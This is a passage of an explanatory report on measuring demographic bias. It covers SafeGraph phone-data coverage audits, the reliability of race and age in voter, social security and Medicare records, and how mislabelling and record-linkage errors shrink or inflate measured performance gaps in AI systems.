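The result would be false if the fault affected only the audit. Voters might have queued in a car park outside the building's outline, or the researchers might have matched the polling place to the wrong building. In either case, the phone count would omit the surge of voters even if SafeGraph recorded everyday visits perfectly. Coston and colleagues think outdoor voting is unlikely in November. They removed many doubtful matches but kept pairs whose addresses differed by one or two words, and the placebo test can't reveal mistakes among those pairs. Checking the addresses and outlines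 against a map would be a more direct test.

The placebo test also can't detect time-varying confounding, which affects traffic only on election day, as the cancelled classes would. If community centres closed to other visitors on election day and fire stations didn't, traffic on ordinary weekdays wouldn't show the difference. Coston and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume there is no such confounding, which they consider reasonable because most polling places are public buildings.

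### From voters on one day to everyone else

The audit covers polling places, but a city wants to know who is missing from counts at clinics and supermarkets. To apply the results to those counts, it has to assume that the audit is free of the selection bias described earlier. The sample leaves out non-voters and people who voted early or by post, and older people who vote early or by post may use phones differently from those who vote in person.

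For age, other evidence makes the assumption plausible. Coston and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 96% of Americans aged 18 to 29 owned a smartphone, compared with 53% of those over 65. That difference would lower coverage of older people almost anywhere.

The same survey gives much less support for the result on race. Smartphone ownership was 82% among white Americans, 80% among Latino Americans and 79% among Black Americans, so ownership can explain little of the gap. People of different races might use different apps or differ in their willingness to share their location. The gap might also come from the buildings where they vote. Until the cause is known, it is hard to say whether the gap would appear in other places, such as a supermarket.

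Coston and colleagues suggest that the true gaps could be larger than the ones they measured, because voters are older and whiter than the general population. But the study has no data on non-voters' visits, so it can't show whether including those visits would widen or narrow the gaps.

Dropping schools, which made up nearly a third of the matched polling places, further limits the results. The study can't show whether coverage at schools varies with visitors' age or race.

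### Places, not people

Coston and colleagues warn that their results describe places. Using them to conclude that SafeGraph misses older individuals would risk the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern across places also holds for the people in them.

Their own figures show how this can go wrong. When they considered age alone, the line that best fitted the data was

coverage (in %) = 2.27 − 0.028 × (percentage of voters over 65).

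Suppose SafeGraph recorded voters over 65 at one rate and younger voters at another, wherever they voted. Coverage at each polling place would be an average of the two rates, weighted by each group's share of voters. The rate for younger voters would be the line's value at 0%, which is 2.27%, and the rate for older voters would be its value at 100%, which is −0.53%.

A negative rate is impossible, but the margin of error includes small positive rates, so differences between individuals alone could still explain the result. If older people differed only in being a little over half as likely as young adults to own a smartphone, however, their rate should be much higher, at about 1.3%. Either older owners also use their phones very differently, or the places where older people vote have lower coverage for other reasons, such as poor reception in rural areas.

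The distinction matters when a city tries to correct the counts, because giving extra weight to older people's phones would not correct the count at a building with poor reception.

### Do later studies agree?

Later studies find that phone data cover some groups and places better than others, but they differ on which ones, partly because they measure coverage differently.

Before the audit, SafeGraph had assessed its own data and concluded that they were "well-sampled across demographic categories". The company estimated where each phone's owner lived from where the phone spent the night. It then assumed that the phone owners in each neighbourhood had the same demographic mix as all the residents. Li, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the bias of mobile location data across spatial scales*, applied this method to five years of SafeGraph data. They divided each group's estimated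 share of phones by its share of the population and subtracted 1, so a positive figure means the group is overrepresented. These are the results for the median state.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | −1.0% | −0.1% | +1.9% | +2.5% | +2.4% |
| Black | +8.8% | +3.4% | −4.6% | −5.8% | −7.1% |
| Hispanic | +2.5% | −0.7% | −5.8% | −5.9% | −2.2% |

This method can detect only whether SafeGraph tracks more phones in some neighbourhoods than in others. It would miss the kind of gap that smartphone ownership would create between age groups within a neighbourhood, so its figures for older people may not contradict the election audit, though they seem to. For example, in a neighbourhood of 1,000 people, 200 of them over 65, SafeGraph might track 100 phones, none of which belongs to an older person. The method would still assign 20 of those phones to older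 residents, matching their share of the population, and show no bias.

The method is more informative about race than age, because American neighbourhoods differ more by race. This makes the finding that Black residents were overrepresented in 2018, the year of the election, harder to reconcile with the audit. North Carolina may have differed from the median state, since state figures that year ranged from −8.3% to +25.7%.

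Another possible explanation is that Li and colleagues counted the phones that SafeGraph tracked, while Coston and colleagues counted visits. SafeGraph tracked phones equal to about 7.2% of the US population in 2018, yet coverage at the polling places was about 1.6%. Most voters with a tracked phone apparently went to vote without SafeGraph recording the visit. A group could have its full share of tracked phones and still be missing from the visit counts if those phones report their location less often.

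*Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara, 2025) counted how many location records each phone produced in April 2019 in the ten largest US cities, using data from an unnamed company. In New York, a fifth of the phones produced about 60% of the records. In all ten cities, phones from poorer neighbourhoods and from neighbourhoods with more Black residents produced fewer records. The reduction associated with the highest shares of Black residents ranged from 16.4% in Los Angeles to 1.4% in San Jose. These results fit the election audit's finding on race, although they too rely on the neighbourhood where a phone is located overnight.

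### How long a result stays valid

The 2018 results might not have held for long, even if they were right at the time. Li and colleagues found that the number of phones SafeGraph tracked varied between 4.5% and 14.5% of the population from 2018 to 2022, and the table above shows that Black residents went from overrepresented to underrepresented. Another company, Advan, took over the product in 2023.

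In *Evaluating Mobility Data for Recreation Monitoring*, Duff, Antia and colleagues (2026) compared data from four unnamed vendors with actual visitor counts. They had no information on age or race, so they could use events that were not useful to Coston and colleagues, including baseball games. At the Milwaukee stadium in 2019, one vendor recorded one phone for every 25 to 100 people attending, or 1% to 4% coverage, similar to that at the polling places.

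By 2022 the same vendor's data were close to useless. Spikes in traffic appeared on the wrong days, and from July games did not show up in the data for any of the 27 stadiums in the study. Across all the vendors tested, phone counts tracked attendance much more closely in 2019 and 2021 than in later years. At a California beach, the number of paying cars per phone fell from over 250 to below 10 within a few days in spring 2022.

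Duff and colleagues suspect that changes in the supply of data contributed to this. Life360, an app that was a major source of location data, stopped selling precise locations in early 2022. They can't confirm the link because vendors don't disclose which apps they use.

Their study also shows that a place's surroundings can affect its phone count. After an oil spill in October 2021, officials fenced off several California beaches. Phone counts fell at Bolsa Chica, which is fairly isolated, but hardly changed at Laguna Beach, which is next to a park that stayed open. In an election audit, subtracting the neighbouring days would remove traffic from nearby places only if that traffic was the same on all three days.

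Coverage can also change during the day. In *Correcting temporal bias in mobility data using time-use surveys*, Sanchez, Gibbs and colleagues (2026) compared phone data from 11 US cities with a national survey of how people spend their time. The phone data sometimes overrepresented an income group at one hour and underrepresented it at another, even at the same type of business. When they corrected for this, their citywide estimates of income segregation barely changed, but those for individual places sometimes changed a lot. The estimate for one restaurant or café in Boston rose from 0.55 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

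An auditor could repeat the election study to update its results, but the work is slow. Polling places change with every election, no national database lists them, and each jurisdiction names its precincts in its own way.

### Can the counts be corrected?

One correction is to give more weight to visits by groups that the phone data undercount. *Mobile phone data analyses for public health research*, a review of the field, describes recent studies that recommend reweighting with census data. Coston and colleagues also suggest weighting by age and race, but point out that this requires knowing those details about a place's visitors. Nobody has those details for most places, which is why the audit needed voter records.

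Researchers usually fill the gap with the demographics of the neighbourhood where each phone is located at night. *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses* (2026) uses census figures in this way to assign phone users to probable age and income groups, and combines them with survey data on how people spend their time. This method can correct for neighbourhoods with too few phones, but it can't show whether the phones in a neighbourhood belong mainly to its younger residents.

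Weights calculated in one place may also be wrong in another. For each of ten cities, Den Nijs and colleagues trained a model on the other nine to predict how much data each neighbourhood would produce. In eight of the ten, it did worse than a model trained on the city itself. An effect can even reverse between cities. In New York, neighbourhoods with more university graduates produced up to 7% less data than the median, but in San Antonio they produced up to 24.6% more. Weights based on North Carolina's voters could therefore make the counts less accurate in another state.

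The same problem arises between data sources. Cabrera and Rowe (2025), in *A systematic machine learning approach to measure and assess biases*, compared four British phone datasets with the 2021 census. Coverage was better in areas with more rural residents for Facebook's data, but worse for a dataset that combined many apps. Combining apps did not reliably reduce bias. *One country, multiple portraits* (2026) also found that coverage bias varies by source and place.

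*Time Profile of U.S. Neighborhoods* (2025), which uses Advan's data to measure time spent at places such as parks and libraries, judges that demographic bias has a minimal effect on its results, but acknowledges that the aggregated data limit direct checks. That judgment may be reasonable for comparing large areas. Li and colleagues found that in 2019 the correlation between the number of phones and the census population was 0.986 across urban counties, but 0.683 across urban census tracts, which are much smaller.

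More information from vendors would help with individual places. Coston and colleagues want SafeGraph to disclose which apps supply its data, so researchers could adjust for what they know about each app's users. Duff and colleagues ask vendors to publish how many apps contribute each month and how much data comes from each, so researchers could at least tell when an old audit no longer applies.

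## Are the age and race in government records right?

Age in American government records is usually right, because officials check birth dates against other documents. Race is less reliable, because some people state it, others leave it blank, and in some files a company has guessed it. Coston and colleagues took both age and race from a voter file, so their result on race is based on less reliable data than their result on age.

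### Birth dates

The North Carolina General Statutes' *Contents of application form* (2020) requires the state's voter registration form to request the applicant's date of birth, race and ethnicity. Officials can check the date of birth because federal law makes states compare each new application with motor vehicle or social security records, according to a National Academies report on voter databases. The agencies that keep those records need a correct birth date to issue a driving licence or pay a pension, but they don't need to know anyone's race.

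Some mistakes still get through. Carolina Demography, a research group at the University of North Carolina, excluded voters with a listed age of 116 or more from its age figures in *How have registered voters in NC shifted demographically over the past decade* (2023). Such ages are presumably placeholders for missing dates. In a Florida phone survey reported in *Verifying Voter Registration Records* by Shino, Martinez and colleagues (2020), 17.7% of registered voters failed to confirm at least one detail in their record, such as their name, address, birth date, sex or race. The error rate for birth dates alone can't be higher than that, and is probably much lower because birth dates, unlike addresses, don't change.

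A more common problem is that the public copy of a record leaves out part of the date. North Carolina's public voter file gives only the year of birth, according to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*. A voter born in 1953 could have been 64 or 65 on election day in November 2018. If an auditor counts everyone born that year as 65, about 15% of them are in the wrong age group, but those misclassified voters make up only about 1% of everyone counted as 65 or over. The missing day and month are a bigger problem for record linkage, because a full birth date is one of the best ways to tell two people apart.

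### Race as voters state it

Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina collect race from voters when they register, and most voters give it. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) used files from these states for 2018 to 2021, with an average of 34 million voters. The share of voters with no stated race was 9.3% in Georgia, 5.6% in North Carolina, 3.3% in Florida and under 1% in the other three states.

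Researchers generally treat stated race as the best measure available, but these files cover only registered voters. They also came from L2, the company that supplied the election audit's voter file. L2 removes voters it considers inactive and puts all Hispanic voters in one group, whatever their race, so a voter who registers as both Black and Hispanic doesn't count as Black.

Carolina Demography found that the share of North Carolina's registered voters with a blank race field rose from 1.9% in 2013 to 9.3% in 2020, then fell to 7.7% in 2023. The North Carolina State Board of Elections' *2026 Primary Election Turnout* lists 68,047 people of undesignated race who voted, a turnout of 9.29%. That implies about 732,000 registered voters with no race on file, or 9.5% of the roll. Ethnicity is blank more often, for 31.5% of registered voters, according to the state's *N.C. Absentee & Early Voting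 Statistics for the 2026 Primary Election* (2026).

One reason is that voters may skip the question. NC SPIN's *The rise of the Nones* explains that many demographic questions on registration forms became optional after a 1993 federal law. Carolina Demography suggests that growing distrust of the election system, or changing ideas about racial identity, could have led more people to skip them.

A computer fault explains some of the blanks more simply. People who registered through the motor vehicle agency's website had given that agency their race, but the site did not pass it on to the elections board. The John Locke Foundation, a North Carolina think tank, noticed the repair when about 181,000 voters left the "other" category in one week, while the white total rose by 148,995 and the Black total by 34,664. The repair may also explain why blanks fell after 2020, but it can't explain the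 rise since then.

The state's summary tables can hide how many voters have no race on file. The February 2026 report divides registered voters into white, Black and other, with 1.31 million people in "other". The turnout figures imply that about 56% of those people have no recorded race. An auditor who treated "other" as a racial group would mostly be studying people who left the question blank or whose answer was lost.

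How much missing race data matters depends on whom the audit covers. Registered voters with no race on file seldom vote, so they made up 4.5% of those who voted in the 2026 primary, about half their share of the roll. An audit of polling places would lose few people by dropping them. An audit that linked all of an app's users to the roll would lose about twice that share, and would have to check whether the app worked differently for them.

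### Race as companies fill it in

Most states don't collect race from voters, so companies that sell national voter files estimate it. One supplier, Organizer, uses the stated race where a state provides it. Elsewhere, it uses a model that gives each voter a probability for each of five groups, then assigns the most probable one. A voter with a 55% chance of being white gets the same label as a voter who wrote "white" on a form, so an auditor who buys only the labels can't tell which ones are estimates.

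*Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics* (Pew Research Center, 2018) matched members of Pew's national survey panel to five companies' voter files and compared the race in each file with the race members had reported to Pew. Depending on the company, the file was right for 74% to 85% of members overall; the range was 81% to 97% for white members, 64% to 75% for Hispanic members and 56% to 76% for Black members. The companies may have changed their models since then, but the test showed that a file can be accurate overall and much less accurate for a smaller group.

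*Evaluating the Quality of a National Voter Registration File Using Administrative Records* (Mira, 2026), presented in May 2026, analyzes one company's 2020 files for all 50 states and Washington, DC. This Census Bureau evaluation is newer and far larger. The bureau's system compares names, birth dates, sex and addresses with federal records and gives each person an anonymous key. Two registrations with the same key belong to the same person, and the key also links a registration to the bureau's records of deaths, race and Hispanic ethnicity.

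| Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Registrations in the files | 200 million | 100% |
| Registrations given a key | 195.6 million | 97.84% of registrations |
| People with more than one registration | 7.1 million | 3.75% of people |
| People registered in more than one state | 5.9 million | 3.16% of people |
| Registrations of people who had died by the end of 2020 | 2.2 million | 1.09% of registrations |

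The bureau could identify almost everyone, which is encouraging for record linkage because it suggests that the names, birth dates and addresses are mostly accurate. Nearly half of the dead voters died after the company had copied the state's file, so only about 0.6% of registrations belonged to dead people when the company got them. But the results differed widely between states. States that withhold more birth dates tended to have fewer registrations with a key, and the highest share of people registered in another state was about eight times the lowest.

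The company's race data matched the bureau's records much less closely. The company had used names and addresses to put each voter into one of 100 ethnic categories, which Mira grouped to match the census categories. Only 81% of the people it called Hispanic were Hispanic in the bureau's records. Agreement was also low for people it labelled Asian, American Indian or Pacific Islander. Because the evaluation tested the company's guesses about race, it provides little evidence about the accuracy of stated race in a state such as North Carolina.

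### Disagreement with federal surveys

Comparing totals takes less work than linking individuals, but the results are harder to interpret. *What We Know and Don't Know About Eligible and Registered Voters* (2025) compared L2's voter files with three federal data sources. Across states, L2's counts of registered voters correlated only very weakly with those from the Current Population Survey, a monthly federal survey that periodically includes questions on voting. Counts for small areas also varied widely. The study mostly couldn't establish which source was wrong, and it recommends using more than one.

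Government records of who voted are probably more accurate than the Current Population Survey (CPS). *The CPS Voting and Registration Supplement Overstates Minority Turnout* (Ansolabehere, Fraga and Schaffner, 2021) compares the two in the six southern states where voters state their race. In 2016, white turnout was 10.8 points above Black turnout in the voter files, but only 3.7 points above it in the survey. Total turnout in the files was within 1.3% of the official figures. The survey relies on people to report whether they voted, and other research has found that Black and Hispanic respondents more often say they voted when they didn't. An auditor who adjusted the voter file to match the survey would probably have made it less accurate.

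### Race in social security files

Social security files cover far more people than voter rolls do, including children and non-citizens with a social security number. Their birth dates are reliable, but their race data are old and increasingly incomplete.

The Social Security Administration's *Why Researchers Now Rely on Surveys for Race Data* (2016) describes how the agency's race categories changed. Until the late 1980s, people applied for a Social Security number on a paper form that asked for their race. Before 1980 the choices were white, Negro and other. The form then had five categories, including Hispanic, and it now has seven races and a separate question on Hispanic ethnicity. A Mexican American who applied in 1970 could not choose Hispanic, so a person's entry could depend on the year they applied.

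Since 1987, parents have been able to request a number when they register a birth in hospital. About 96% of new numbers are now issued this way. The state sends the agency details from the birth registration but not race, which is on the birth certificate for medical and health use only. Immigrants who get a number through the visa process don't give the agency their race either. The agency stopped publishing race tables for one of its main benefit programmes after 2002 and for the other after 2009.

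Race is therefore missing more often for younger people. An auditor who linked a lender's customers to these files would find race for many people in their sixties but almost nobody in their twenties. If the auditor dropped everyone whose race was missing, the audit would cover mostly older customers and miss any problem specific to young Black borrowers.

Which internal file the auditor gets also matters. The Social Security Administration explained in 1999 that one file contains every application a person has made, with its date and race code, while another, used for earnings, contains a single undated race code that is never updated. With the dated file, an auditor can at least see which set of race categories a person had to choose from.

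These gaps spread to other records, including those of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. Medicare takes race from social security files and then applies an algorithm to improve the data. Race is still missing for 3.3 million people, or about 5% of those enrolled, according to Axios' *Medicare has a data problem* (2022). The US health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, checked the accuracy of the remaining data by comparing it with how nursing home residents described themselves. Of the residents Medicare listed as Hispanic, 28% did not describe themselves that way, nor did 46% of those it listed as American Indian or Alaska Native, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Medicare needs better data on race and ethnicity*. Nursing home residents may not be typical of everyone on Medicare.

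Records sometimes disagree because people change how they describe themselves, not because of a clerical error. In *Ethnoracial Transformations*, Anders, Campbell and colleagues linked answers from the 2010 census to later surveys and social security records. They found substantial movement between many racial categories over the decade, and more people started identifying as Hispanic than stopped. An old entry may therefore have been right when the person made it. Which entry is better for an audit depends on how race might affect the system. If staff or software react to a customer's name or appearance, neither entry captures that exactly.

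### Voters wrongly marked as having moved

An old address can stop an auditor from finding the right record, even if the birth date and race in it are correct. *Voter Registration* (2023), a white paper from MIT's election research group, cites an estimate that about 70% of Americans are registered at their current address. Election offices try to remove outdated entries but can mistakenly remove people who never moved.

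*The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (Huber, Meredith and colleagues, 2021) measured such mistakes in Wisconsin. In October 2017, a data-sharing group of states told Wisconsin that 341,855 of its registered voters might have moved. The group had compared the state's roll with driving licence records, postal address changes and other states' rolls. Wisconsin sent each of these voters a postcard and removed all but the 6,153 who replied that their registration was still valid.

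Some of the people Wisconsin had removed turned up to vote in February 2018. The state restored about 12,000 registrations and listed most of the others in special books at polling places. Anyone listed who still lived at their old address could sign the book and vote. The researchers collected the books from a random sample of areas, recorded 60,145 voter numbers and looked them up in the state's voter files from before and after that year's elections.

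The researchers estimate that at least 4% of the people in the books voted at the address they had supposedly left. The true error rate must be higher, since some people who hadn't moved also didn't vote. Among those who did vote, about 9% voted at the old address. The researchers think this figure is probably too high for the whole group, because people who voted somewhere new were harder to trace.

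The mistakes were more common for minority voters. About 2.7% of white people in the books voted at the old address, compared with 6.5% of minorities. Higher turnout among minorities doesn't explain the difference, because among people in the books who voted, about 10% of white voters, 17% of Hispanic voters and 21% of Black voters did so at the old address. The comparison used inferred race, which also contains errors. Comparing people within the same municipality reduced the difference by about a third.

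Huber and colleagues had expected flats and large households to explain much of the difference, because flat numbers and shared surnames make records harder to match. But people in flats and shared households were slightly less likely to be affected by a mistake. The researchers now suspect frequent moves. Someone who moves out and later moves back has several addresses on record, and the newest entry may not be the current home. Minority voters move more often, so this would affect them more.

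For an auditor, one such clean-up does little direct damage, since the estimated 9,015 people who voted at their old address were about 0.15% of the state's registered voters. But the error is systematic, because it makes frequent movers, who are already harder to match by address, more likely to be missing. Later lists had similar errors. WPR, Wisconsin's public radio service, reports that about 7% of the 232,579 people on a 2019 list said they hadn't moved. Rules elsewhere may be even less accurate. Swift and Loving studied changes to 35.5 million registrations and found that places required to send notices to people who hadn't voted recently were worse at identifying who had moved.

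### What wrong labels do to a gap

Suppose an auditor has two groups, A and B, and some of the labels are wrong. Let a be the share of people labelled A who really belong to B, and b the share of people labelled B who really belong to A. Write qA and qB for the system's true error rates in the two groups. If, within each true group, the system works equally well for people with right and wrong labels, the auditor will measure

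error rate for those labelled A = (1 − a)qA + a·qB

error rate for those labelled B = b·qA + (1 − b)qB.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

measured gap = (1 − a − b) × (qB − qA).

Suppose the true error rates are 10% for group A and 20% for group B, and that a = 5% of the people labelled A are really in B, while b = 10% of the people labelled B are really in A. The measured rates are then 10.5% and 19%, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) proves that random mislabelling scales a gap down, and *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) gives the scaling factor as 1 − a − b. If a and b add up to 100%, both labelled groups contain the same mix of people and the measured gap is zero. For a false positive rate, a and b must be the shares among people without the predicted outcome,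 which may differ from the shares in the labelled groups as a whole.

The formula uses the share of people in each labelled group whose label is wrong, but accuracy tests often report a different figure, such as the share of Black people who are labelled correctly. In the worst file Pew tested, 56% of Black panel members had the right label. At that rate, a file covering 100 Black and 500 white users would label 56 of the Black users correctly. If it labels the other 44 white and makes no mistakes about white users, only 8% of the people labelled white are Black, and a 10-point gap is measured as 9.2 points. If it also labels 25 of the white users Black, they make up 31% of the people labelled Black, and the measured gap falls to 6.1 points. Mislabelling a small fraction of the larger group can therefore shrink the measured gap more than mislabelling nearly half of the smaller group.

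The Medicare check reports the right kind of figure for estimating how much these errors shrink a measured gap. If 28% of the people listed as Hispanic are not Hispanic, and the errors are random, the measured gap between Hispanic and other patients would be at most 72% of the true gap. With the 19% disagreement in the Census Bureau's evaluation, it would be at most 81%. Using birth years causes a much smaller error, turning a 10-point gap between age groups into one of about 9.9.

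An auditor who knows a and b can calculate the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 1 − a − b. If the auditor knows only that a + b is between 5% and 25%, a measured gap of 8.5 points means the true gap is between 8.9 and 11.3 points.

This correction fails when mislabelled people get better or worse service than others in their true group. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people labelled A belong to B, and 100 of the 1,000 labelled B belong to A, while the true error rates stay at 10% for group A and 20% for group B. If a group's mislabelled members have a higher error rate than the group as a whole, its correctly labelled members must have a lower one, and vice versa.

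| Error rate for B members labelled A | Error rate for A members labelled B | Measured rate, labelled A | Measured rate, labelled B | Measured gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10.5% | 19.0% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 20% | 9.0% | 20.5% | 11.5 |
| 60% | 10% | 12.5% | 17.0% | 4.5 |

In the top row, the labels are wrong at random. In the middle row, the system treats people according to whatever produced the wrong label, and the measured gap is larger than the true one. This could happen when race is guessed from names and addresses. *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (Argyle and Barber, 2023) found that a common method is most likely to mislabel minority voters as white when they live in wealthy, highly educated areas. If a lender's model also makes fewer mistakes in those areas, the Black borrowers it serves best are the most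 likely to be counted as white.

The bottom row could arise if disordered paperwork caused both the wrong race code and the system's mistake. For example, a fraud model might flag people whose records conflict, and those people might also be the most likely to have an outdated race code. The members of group B for whom the model errs most would then be recorded as A and raise group A's error rate. In the most extreme cases, with the same a and b, a true gap of 10 points could appear as low as −1.5 or as high as 28.5.

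The auditor therefore also needs a sample of the system's own users who have stated their race. Within each stated race, the auditor can then compare the system's error rates for users whose recorded race matches what they stated and users whose recorded race doesn't. A national accuracy figure for the voter file can't replace this sample, because it doesn't measure how the system performed for anyone.

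## What do missed and false matches do to the measured gap?

A missed match removes a user from the audit, and a false match attaches another person's race, age or outcome to the user. Even if the government records are accurate, either error can make a performance gap look smaller or larger than it is, or make one appear where none exists.

### How missed matches hide a gap

Suppose an app has 1,000 Black users and 1,000 white users. It makes a mistake for 30% of users who moved recently and 10% of other users, regardless of race. Half of the Black users and a fifth of the white users moved recently. The app therefore makes a mistake for 20% of Black users and 14% of white users, a gap of 6 percentage points.

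The auditor links users to a voter roll by name, birth date and address to find out their race. This works better for people who haven't moved. Suppose the auditor links 90% of them and 40% of movers.

| | Black users | White users |
|---|---|---|
| Settled users linked | 450 of 500 | 720 of 800 |
| Movers linked | 200 of 500 | 80 of 200 |
| Errors among linked users | 105 | 96 |
| Measured error rate | 16.2% | 12.0% |
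| True error rate | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The measured gap is about 4.2 points. If the auditor can't link any movers, both measured rates are 10% and the gap disappears, even though every record is correct.

For each group, the distortion is

measured error rate − true error rate = Cov(L, E) / P(L),

where L is 1 for a linked user and 0 for anyone else, and E is 1 if the system made a mistake for that user. The covariance, Cov(L, E), is negative if linked users have fewer errors than unlinked ones. Here the distortion is −3.8 points for Black users and −2.0 for white users, so the gap shrinks by 1.8. Linkage is harmless when being linked is unrelated to quality within each group, because both covariances are then zero.

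Different match rates don't violate this condition by themselves. The auditor in the example links 65% of Black users and 80% of white users. If the linked users had been a random sample of each group, the measured gap would still be 6 points on average.

Equal match rates don't guarantee a correct result either. Suppose half the users of each race are movers, so the app fails 20% of both groups. The auditor links 65% of each group: 450 settled people and 200 movers among Black users, and 325 of each among white users. The measured error rate is 16.2% for Black users and 20% for white users, so the app seems to serve white users worse.

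Missed matches cause a different kind of error when an auditor assumes that an event didn't happen because no record of it was linked to the person. *Reflections on modern methods*, a guide to linkage errors, gives the example of researchers who use links to death records to work out who has died. An audit of a reoffending score has the same problem if it counts everyone without a matching arrest record as not rearrested.

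Suppose police rearrest 500 of 1,000 defendants in one group, and the score flags 70% of those 500 and 30% of the others. If the auditor fails to match 50 of the rearrests to defendants, 35 correctly flagged people count as false positives. The measured false positive rate is then 185 out of 550, or 33.6%, while the true rate is 30%. A second group with the same true rates and no missed matches would still show 30%, so the auditor would report a gap of 3.6 points that doesn't exist.

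### Who fails to link

Some of the best evidence comes from the anonymous keys that the Census Bureau gives to people it can identify in federal records. Bond, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *The Nature of the Bias When Studying Only Linkable Person Records*, examined about 4.5 million responses a year to the American Community Survey.

| Share of people given a key | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
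| Everyone | 88.1% | 92.6% |
| White | 89.8% | 93.5% |
| Black | 85.8% | 91.4% |
| Hispanic | 74.4% | 87.1% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 84.1% | 90.9% |
| Aged 75 and over | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| In poverty | 79.1% | 88.5% |
| Moved within the US in the past year | 81.8% | 91.0% |
| Moved from abroad in the past year | 50.3% | 72.1% |
| Not a US citizen | 56.7% | 78.2% |

Some people, such as newborns and recent immigrants, are not in the federal files. Others are listed under an old address or a different form of their name. Hispanic respondents, for example, may give both a maternal and a paternal surname, which makes their names harder to match.

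Once Bond and colleagues held characteristics such as citizenship, income and English ability constant, the Hispanic shortfall in 2009 fell from 16.3 points to 3.7. Most of the shortfall therefore reflects those characteristics, but it can still distort an audit if they also affect how well the AI system works. A speech recognition system, for example, might work worse for people who speak little English.

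The differences also depend on the linkage method. For the 2010 survey, the bureau tested extra searches, including one that looked for people through relatives and others they had lived with before. It also added people who have a taxpayer number but no social security number. With these changes, the raw Hispanic shortfall fell to 6.5 points.

*Non-Random Assignment of Individual Identifiers and Selection into Linked Data* (2026), a Census Bureau study of surveys from 2005 to 2022, found that the share of people with a key still varied widely between groups. It also found that the workers the bureau could link earned more on average than surveyed workers overall.

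The voter registrations that Mira studied received keys more often, at nearly 98%. But registered voters are adult citizens, so a voter roll excludes many of the people in the table who were hardest to link. An auditor who links an app's users to a voter roll will lose most of those people however good the matching is.

### How the comparison of names affects who is missed

When a log contains no identity numbers, the result also depends on how the auditor compares names. *Does the ethnicity of your name affect how your records are matched*, in the International Journal of Population Data Science, describes a November 2026 study by Dharmawimala and colleagues of more than 300 million US voter records. They found about 305,000 surname pairs and 67,000 first-name pairs in which a person's name differed between files, and scored each pair with several standard methods. The same method produced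 different ranges of scores for different ethnic groups, and a single pair's score sometimes varied widely between methods.

A score that is too low doesn't always cause a missed match, because the other fields may make up for it. *Cluster-based name embeddings reduce ethnic disparities in record linkage quality* (Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues, 2026) measured missed matches by altering some of the names in copies of 848,566 North Carolina voter records and trying to link the altered copies back to the originals. When the researchers altered the same share of names in every group, missed matches differed fairly little between groups. They then ran a stress test that altered about 1% of white voters' names and a far larger share of the names in minority groups.

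| Method | White, missed | Black, missed | Hispanic, missed | Asian, missed | False matches, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of spelling | 2.6% | 15.8% | 63.1% | 56.0% | 1.8% |
| The same, giving common names less weight | 15.3% | 23.9% | 51.5% | 46.1% | 0.6% |
| Similarity of first names' structure, with spelling of surnames | 18.1% | 18.7% | 28.3% | 21.9% | 4.3% |

Because the researchers chose the error rates, these figures can be used to compare methods but not to estimate how often real audits miss people. In the actual voter roll, only 0.17% of first names and 0.67% of surnames changed from one year to the next.

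Giving common names less weight narrowed the difference between Black and white voters from 13.1 points to 8.6, but only because it missed more people in both groups, with a larger increase among white voters. The structural method describes each first name by features such as its length and its ratio of vowels to consonants, and treats names with similar features as close. It nearly eliminated the difference between Black and white voters, but produced almost eight times as many false matches as the method in the row above.

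An overall match rate can hide differences between groups. In an illustration from the journal's summary, a method finds 95% of the matches for the largest group and 65% for a minority, but its overall rate is still close to 90%.

### How false matches change a gap

When an auditor takes only race from the government record, a false match gives the user somebody else's race. Suppose 10% of links in both groups are false and lead to random people on a roll with the same racial mix as the app's users. The measured gap is then 90% of the true one, so a true gap of 6 points is measured as 5.4. Random labelling errors shrink the gap in the same way. According to *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data*, false matches usually weaken associations like this, but not always.

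False matches are more dangerous when the outcome also comes from the record. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* warns that they can create associations that don't exist. For example, a lender's model might wrongly predict whether borrowers will repay for 10% of people in each of two groups. If the auditor attaches a stranger's repayment record, the prediction will look wrong about half the time. With false matches for 1% of one group and 8% of the other, the measured error rates are 10.4% and 13.2%. The model appears to work worse for the second group only because the auditor linked that group's records less accurately.

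Common surnames can cause this kind of imbalance. The U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026) reports that 14.2% of Hispanic Americans have one of their group's ten most common surnames, compared with 4.4% of white Americans. If the ten names in each group were equally common, about 1 in 500 random pairs of Hispanic Americans would share one of them, compared with about 1 in 5,200 pairs of white Americans. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 35 surnames cover a quarter of Hispanic Americans and 45 cover a quarter of Asian Americans.

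The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Statement regarding the advisory opinion to curb false identity matching* made the same point in 2021 about companies that check tenants and job applicants. It warned that matching by name alone was likely to cause more errors for Hispanic, Black and Asian people, because their surnames are less varied. The agency later withdrew the opinion along with dozens of other guidance documents, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

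The number of false matches depends on the file, because a Hispanic user will have fewer namesakes on a roll with few Hispanic voters. Their effect on the measured gap also depends on what the auditor takes from the matched record. In the 2020 census, 91% of people named Garcia identified as Hispanic, so linking one Garcia to another will usually give the right ethnicity, but it is much less likely to give the right age or repayment history.

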